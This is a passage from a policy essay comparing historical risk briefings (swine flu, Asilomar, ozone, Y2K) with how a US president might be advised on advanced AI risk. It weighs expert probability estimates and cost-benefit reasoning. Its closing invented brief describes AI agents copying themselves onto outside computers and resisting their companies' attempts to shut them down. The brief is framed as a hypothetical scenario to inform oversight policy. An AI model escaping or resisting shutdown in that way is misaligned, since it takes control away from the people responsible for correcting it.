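The United States did not endorse the second edition. Bengio told TIME in February 2026 that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version. Later that month Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI." That objection doesn't really fit the report, which makes no rules and leaves every decision to national governments. A better objection is that Bengio campaigns for precautions, so readers might suspect him of choosing evidence to suit his views. The report records disagreements among its experts, which partly addresses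 that concern.

Kratsios or Clayton could still use the report to brief Trump, whether or not the country signed it, but they would have to update it first. It predates Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 and the summer's break-ins, so it doesn't cover the events that led Trump to create the Force.

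## Which methods fit advanced AI and which do not

Whoever briefs Donald Trump on severe AI risk can copy any method earlier advisers used, but each one depended on features of the danger it dealt with. John Koskinen could coordinate the year 2000 repairs partly because everyone knew the date and programmers could test for the fault in advance. AI has no known date to prepare for, and nobody can test for some of its dangers in advance.

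Most published comparisons between AI and earlier technologies concern treaties and regulators, not briefings, but they raise the same problem of which precedent fits. Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organization RAND. He found that none was a perfect match and that the right model depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI needs huge resources and hardware that inspectors can monitor, controls like those on nuclear material might suit it. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, genetic engineering is the closer precedent.

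### The features that decide

Whether a method works depends largely on six features of the danger. Experts can estimate odds more reliably if they agree on how the harm would happen. A deadline forces decisions, and substitutes make a ban cheaper. Whoever holds the evidence can withhold it. Rules are harder to enforce when many people must comply, and a government has less room to wait and correct its mistakes if it cannot reverse the harm.

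| Case | Agreed mechanism | Known deadline | Substitutes | Who held the evidence | Who had to comply | Could the harm be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | Partly; nobody knew how deadly the virus was | The next flu season | Not relevant | Health officials and flu specialists | A few vaccine makers and millions of volunteers | No |
| Gene splicing, 1976 | No | No | Weakened bacteria | The scientists doing the work | Mostly people with federal grants | Not if a germ spread |
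| Carbon dioxide, 1977 | Yes, but not the amount of warming | No | Few and costly | Government and university scientists | Nearly every country and industry | Not for about a thousand years |
| Ozone, 1987 | Mostly | No | Within about six years | NASA, universities and chemical companies | A few large producers, then most countries | Yes, over decades |
| Year 2000 problem, 1998 | Yes | January 1, 2000 | Repaired software | Each organization, for its own systems | Every organization with old software | Mostly |
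| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Yes, but not the odds | No | Safer experiments for some questions | The laboratories and their funders | The holders of 18 grants or contracts | Not if a pandemic began |
| Advanced AI, 2026 | For hacking, yes; for loss of control, no | No | Weaker models for some tasks | Mostly the companies | A few leading companies in at least two countries, and many users of copied models | A company can withdraw a model it runs, but not copies others hold |

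The AI row covers at least two dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds robust evidence for some harms, including those from software vulnerabilities. For dangers that depend on future abilities, it relies on modeling, laboratory studies and theory. A method that works for AI hacking can therefore fail for loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system.

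### A short memo with a range

Frank Press gave Jimmy Carter a range of warming from 0.5 to 5°C and asked for steps that made sense at any point in that range. That approach suits AI well, because steps such as testing models and reporting accidents are inexpensive enough to be worth taking under most estimates of the danger.

Press's single range does not suit a memo on advanced AI. It described the size of an effect that specialists expected. AI hacking is already happening, while many experts think loss of control will never happen. Putting both on one scale would hide this difference, so each danger needs its own line.

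An AI memo would also go out of date sooner. Press was looking 60 years ahead, while the international report of February 2026 was out of date by the summer. An AI memo should give the date when a new one will replace it.

Press mainly asked for research, and some writers want AI policy to start with research too. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that regulation should aim first to help people identify and study the risks, and they set out 15 goals for doing so. They also warn that demands for strong evidence helped industry delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, takes a similar view and counts theory, simulations and historical cases as evidence alongside observed harm.

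This approach fell short in the carbon dioxide case. Carter got the research, but Press had never said which finding should lead to which action, so the better 1979 estimate had little effect. Advisers could strengthen a request for AI research by stating in advance which results would justify tighter rules.

### Asking for the odds

In 1976 health officials refused to give Gerald Ford the odds of a pandemic. On AI the difficulty is the opposite, because experts offer many estimates that differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on the risk of human extinction. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median "superforecaster," someone with a strong record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median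 estimate was 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

The widest gap comes from a follow-up study that brought together people who disagreed. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) reports that the skeptics' estimate was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%, which is 250 times higher. All these figures predate the models of 2026, so they are better evidence of how far apart experts were than of what experts think now.

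The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government that limits people's freedom must be able to justify the probabilities it relies on. They consider three ways to estimate those probabilities. The first is to use past events, as car insurers do with accidents, but nothing like human extinction caused by AI has happened before. The second is to use a model, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, but nobody has such a model for AI. The third is personal judgment, which varies enormously.

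A good track record does not solve this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true odds of everything, except that one never gives a figure below some floor, ε. The two differ only on rare events, and there only slightly. Under the logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart is roughly

1 ÷ ε⁴

With a floor of 1%, that is 100 million forecasts. So a person who always exaggerates rare dangers could have an excellent record on elections and wars.

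They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to work on it. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible.

Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using risk estimates in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that everyone already acts on some estimate. They say that restricting AI would probably increase the danger, and she asks by how much. In a comment on the pair's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander argued similarly that if the odds are so uncertain, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make things worse.

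The swine flu case supports Hickman, because when officials would not give odds, the health secretary made his own prediction. But flu specialists could look back at earlier pandemics, so their odds had a firmer basis than any odds of human extinction from AI.

Hickman also values seeing how estimates change over time. On December 15, 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. The estimate was 45% by late January and jumped to 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. The example is less helpful for extinction forecasts, because nobody will be able to score them.

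Her better idea is to ask people in advance what would change their minds. She imagines a skeptic who puts the risk at 1 in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. The skeptic thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI cyberattack will shut down the power grid for a day, and the worried person thinks the chance is 80%. She suggests that if such an attack happened, the skeptic might raise their estimate of the risk to 1 in 1,000.

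That is too large a move. Let p be someone's odds of catastrophe, q the chance they gave the warning sign, and s the chance of seeing the sign if a catastrophe is coming. After the sign appears, the new odds are

p × s ÷ q

Because s cannot exceed 1, the skeptic's odds can rise at most a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000. But her principle is sound, and an adviser can use the formula to check whether experts' estimates are consistent with one another.

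The odds of harm from advanced AI also depend on what people do. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI companies already try to make their systems controllable, so there is no clear "no precautions" baseline. Koskinen had the same problem before 2000, because any Y2K forecast depended on how much repair work got done. An adviser can handle this by asking for the odds under present policy and under each option.

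A doctoral student commenting on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter argued that the odds matter only in relation to particular decisions. If a measure would be worthwhile under every expert's estimate, or under none of them, the president can decide on it without knowing who is right.

Lohn wants leaders to ask two more questions: how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. His example is a six-sided die on which someone has seen one star and two blanks, with three sides hidden. The best guess for a star is 1 in 3, from the sides in view. But the evidence for a star covers only one side in six, the evidence against covers two, and the rest is ignorance. If C is the weight of evidence for a disaster and N the weight against it, the probability is

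C ÷ (C + N)

An expert who gives C as 0.25 and N as 0.75 puts the odds at 25%. So does an expert who gives 0.001 and 0.003, and who knows almost nothing. A president should treat those answers very differently, but a single figure makes them look alike. Lohn admits that experts may be no better at judging the weight of evidence than at judging odds, and that different ways of combining their answers can give strange results. Asking both questions is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and shows which experts are guessing.

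### Weighing costs and benefits

The economists who advised Ronald Reagan compared the cost of cutting CFCs with the deaths the cuts would prevent. For a measure that removes only part of a danger, the expected-loss rule becomes

p × r × L > C

where r is the share of the danger that the measure removes, L is the loss and C is now the cost of the measure. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, and that a measure would remove a tenth of the danger. Both figures are invented. At the skeptics' odds of 0.1%, the measure is worth up to $10 billion. At the concerned group's 25%, it is worth up to $2.5 trillion. Both groups should accept a testing program that costs $1 billion, and they should disagree about anything that costs $100 billion.

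Discounting matters less than it did for ozone, because many of the feared AI dangers are near-term. At a 10% discount rate, a loss ten years away still counts for about two-fifths of its full value.

The harder figure to estimate is r. Reagan's advisers agreed that fewer CFCs would mean more ozone and argued only about how much. On AI, people disagree about whether some measures would help at all. Supporters of a slowdown think it would give researchers time to make the models safer. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would probably increase the danger, and Trump's officials fear that China would take the lead. If r might be negative, a better estimate of the odds of catastrophe does not settle the argument, because supporters and opponents of a measure can both cite the same danger.

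Some writers have asked why the ozone treaty worked and whether a similar approach could work for AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the treaty's success to scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and money and technology for poorer countries. It adds that AI moves faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate competitive effects. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) credits the treaty's clearly defined scope, which is harder to achieve for AI because a list of chemicals stays accurate much longer than a list of models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar objection to copying nuclear treaties, which is that governments shared a reaction to Hiroshima but have no shared view of AI.

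The list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes the ozone treaty look easier than it was. Reagan chose his position before the science was settled, and both the substitutes and the fund for poorer countries came after the treaty. Governments can act before settled science, substitutes and funding are all in place. But chemists in 1987 knew roughly what a safer refrigerant would look like, while nobody knows how to build an AI system that can do everything the most advanced models do and is reliably under control.

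The treaty's scheduled controls and regular reviews would suit AI better than the economists' calculation. Officials could set a rule to take effect on a fixed date unless reviewers found it unnecessary, so they would not have to reopen the argument each time a new model appeared.

### Rules that researchers write for themselves

The 1975 Asilomar conference on gene splicing is a popular precedent for AI. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, held a meeting there and published a list of AI principles. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the original conference as evidence that dangerous research can go ahead under careful controls, and says it led to decades of work without "a single documented public health incident."

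The most detailed study of the comparison, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), which Grace wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk organization, gives the rules less credit. She concluded that the dangers were close to nonexistent, so the lack of accidents does not show that the rules worked. MIRI's *New report* (2015) noted that nobody had independently checked her conclusions, but her findings agree with what biologists learned about the harmless K-12 bacteria. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists will obey rules and that research can survive them, but poor evidence that the same rules would contain a real danger.

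Grace gives an example of how little such rules might achieve. Suppose that an organism escapes from a laboratory once a month and better procedures halve the rate. If the organism causes a brief stomachache, the procedures halve the harm, but if one escape would destroy civilization, they only delay the disaster by about a month.

In 2015 she saw two large differences between Asilomar and work on AI safety. The biologists faced immediate dangers, while people expected the AI dangers to be at least 15 years away. Leading biologists also warned about their own field, which AI researchers rarely did. Both differences have since shrunk. AI agents broke into real systems in 2026, and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of some leading AI companies have warned about the technology.

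The remaining differences are commercial pressure and the number of people involved. Paul Berg, who led the Asilomar effort, pointed out that most gene-splicing researchers worked in public institutions, while most AI scientists work for companies, according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*. Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that only a "very tiny number of people" did such work in the 1970s, which made it possible to control. Few companies build the most advanced AI also, but they compete fiercely and many other people can use what they release.

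Voluntary safety guidelines can work even when private companies own the technology. Grace found that companies followed the gene-splicing guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, although nothing required them to. The companies had more money for safety, and they feared lawsuits and a new law. AI companies have less to fear, because their accord is voluntary and the administration opposes legislation.

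Grace also reports that Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer all noticed that biologists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's might not be. An AI company judging its own model has the same bias, and also a commercial reason to consider the model safe. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) recounts Shobita Parthasarathy's argument in *Science* that the Asilomar conference may have made it harder for scientists to consider the public's concerns. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses the examples of nuclear weapons, biotechnology and polygraph testing to argue that it is never enough for experts to police themselves.

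Graded containment transfers best to advanced AI, and Anthropic modeled its safety levels on the biologists' in 2023. A company can isolate a model more strictly as its abilities grow, just as a laboratory adds barriers for a more dangerous germ. The biologists also weakened the bacteria without spoiling their experiments, but a company that weakened its model would lose much of what it wanted to sell. Even the weakened bacteria turned out hardier than the biologists believed, so AI companies should not put much trust in one reassuring test. An outside body would need to check the companies' rules and have the power to enforce them.

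### A pause

The government could pause gain-of-function research in 2014 because it was funding the work. Most work on the leading AI models is privately funded, so a pause in federal funding would stop very little of it. Federal agencies could refuse to buy from companies that broke a pause, but other customers would keep paying those companies.

Voluntary pauses have worked in small academic fields. Scientists worldwide observed the 1974 moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments, and the bird flu researchers stopped for a year. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, for at least six months. None of the leading companies did. The biologists had deferred a few kinds of experiment that had not yet led to products, while the AI companies would have had to delay their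 next product without knowing whether their rivals would too.

A mandatory pause would need a means of enforcement other than cutting off grants. Vermeer observes that effective controls usually focus on physical things, and training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialized chips in large data centers that are hard to hide. Officials could therefore monitor the chips. This would probably take an act of Congress, and it would not stop developers in other countries unless their governments agreed.

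The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research dragged on because it had no end date. An AI pause would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal of money, so it would be more likely to fail because they got it lifted before anyone had answered the safety questions. The order would need both an end date and a list of the findings required to end the pause sooner.

### One coordinator

Comparisons with the year 2000 problem became common in 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. In *Corporate America’s AI Defense Is Starting to Borrow from the 1990s Y2K*, Pethokoukis (2026) wrote that companies were beginning to copy the 1990s repair effort. *Y2K*, a post on an AI safety forum, presents that effort as a success in international coordination worth repeating with more advanced AI.

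In *Y2K 2.0*, Dash (2026) sees the same scramble to update everything at once as before 2000, but says organizations now do not know which of their systems have the flaws, and "we don't know what date the new millennium starts." Semafor's *Anthropic’s Mythos won’t solve the cybersecurity crisis* (2026) adds that the Y2K effort was meant to prevent a meltdown, while computer security has already broken down.

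Even so, a coordinator suits the risk of AI hacking fairly well. Companies that repair their software protect themselves, as they did before 2000, so a coordinator can rely on persuasion and shared information. Loss of control is different, because a company that released an uncontrollable system would bear only a small part of the damage. A coordinator would have to persuade companies to pay for safeguards mainly for other people's benefit, which Koskinen never had to do.

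Both dangers lack a deadline, which is a problem. The budget office warned in 2000 that work on computer security, unlike work on the date problem, would never be finished. Later experience supports this. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that early attempts to centralize cyber policy, including George W. Bush's appointment of a single official, did not produce a lasting White House coordinator. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has a deadline of 120 days, compared with Koskinen's 23 months, but it applies only to the force itself.

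The historian Zachary Loeb argues in *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026) that the year 2000 problem was mainly about dependence. Official standards allowed two-digit years, and decades later power, telephones and banking all relied on software that used them. He thinks AI is entering the same systems in the same way, and that talk of doomsday distracts people from this. A coordinator could make the list that Dash says is missing, beginning with the essential services that would fail if a widely used AI system stopped working. Officials could track progress on that list every quarter, as Koskinen did with repairs.

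### Learning from six cases

All these judgments rest on only six cases. If each of the six features were a yes or no, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the cases could cover at most six of them. When two cases turned out differently, the reason could be the method, any of the features, the president or luck, and no one can rerun a case such as 1976 with a different memo to find out which.

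Selection makes this worse, because the six cases all reached the White House and left good records, while warnings that an aide threw away left little trace. Vermeer chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models. People also judge past cases by how they ended. Ford's order to make swine flu vaccine looks like a blunder because no pandemic came, although the odds in March justified it. Asilomar is remembered as a triumph partly because the danger turned out not to be real.

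Suppose, using invented figures, that someone thinks a method is equally likely to work nine times in ten or three times in ten. One success should raise their confidence in the higher success rate from 50% to 75%. But if people remember every success and only a third of the failures, a remembered success should raise it only to about 63%.

Grace accepts that her study adds "only one data point," but argues that one can be valuable when there are few. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that many academic fields compare cases to find general lessons. It uses the tobacco and oil industries as warnings about hidden evidence, but says it is not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives.

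The safest lessons come from faults that people could have seen at the time. The 2014 pause had no end date, and the 1976 vaccination plan had no agreed stopping point. Both omissions would have been faults even if a pandemic had followed.

### A one-page brief

The brief below applies these lessons to one AI danger. The specialists, their findings and every figure in it are invented.

> To the President, from the Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy
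>
> Subject: AI agents that escape their operators' control
>
> An AI agent could copy itself onto outside computers, keep running after its company tries to stop it, and disrupt banks or power supplies. We put the damage at about $2 trillion.
>
> We asked nine specialists for the chance of this within three years under present policy. The lowest answer was 0.2%, the middle one 2% and the highest 15%. We have not averaged them.
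>
> Agents have broken into outside systems during tests. None has kept running after its company tried to stop it. Nobody knows whether better models will be easier or harder to stop.
>
> Three of the nine think the disaster implausible, because an escaped agent would soon run out of computing power. One thinks our proposals are too weak. The Commerce Department fears that new rules would help China catch up.
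>
> We recommend two conditions in every federal AI contract. Companies would report any escape within three days, and show every quarter that they can shut their agents down. This would cost $250 million and might remove a tenth of the danger. Both conditions end after a year unless you renew them.
>
> We do not recommend a one-year halt to training larger models. It would cost $300 billion and might remove half of the danger. We ask only to draft the bill, so that Congress could act quickly.
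>
> We would recommend the halt if an agent kept running for a day after its company tried to stop it and most of the nine then put the danger above 30%. In a year we will ask them all again, and we would let the contract conditions end if the middle answer had fallen below about 0.1%.
>
> Approve both steps ___ Approve the contract conditions only ___ Disapprove ___

The cheap steps are worth their cost even at the most skeptical specialist's estimate of the odds. A tenth of $2 trillion is $200 billion, so the contract conditions are worthwhile if the odds exceed $250 million ÷ $200 billion, or about 0.125%. The halt is worthwhile only if the odds exceed 30%, which is higher than anyone's estimate. The president can therefore decide now without choosing among the specialists' estimates.

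The brief also prepares for the day when that changes. Suppose each specialist says in advance how likely the warning sign is in the coming year, and all agree that it has a 90% chance of appearing if the disaster is on its way. The earlier formula then gives their new odds:

| Specialist | Odds now | Chance of the warning sign | Odds if it appears | Odds if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.2% | 1% | 18% | 0.02% |
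| Middle | 2% | 5% | 36% | 0.2% |
| Highest | 15% | 40% | 34% | 2.5% |

Before the warning sign, the highest estimate is 75 times the lowest. After it, all three are within a factor of two, and two of them favor the halt. The president also learns something about the specialists whether or not the sign appears, because one gave it a 1% chance and another 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor reject odds of extinction but accept forecasts like these, which people can check within a year or so.

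The result assumes that a disaster would give warning. If the chance of seeing the sign first were only 50%, a quiet year would lower the middle estimate from 2% to about 1%, not 0.2%, and the president should be slower to relax. The weakest figures in the brief are the shares of the danger that each step would remove, because no one has measured them for any real AI precaution. If the halt removed only a fifth of the danger, it would be worth its cost only at odds above 75%.
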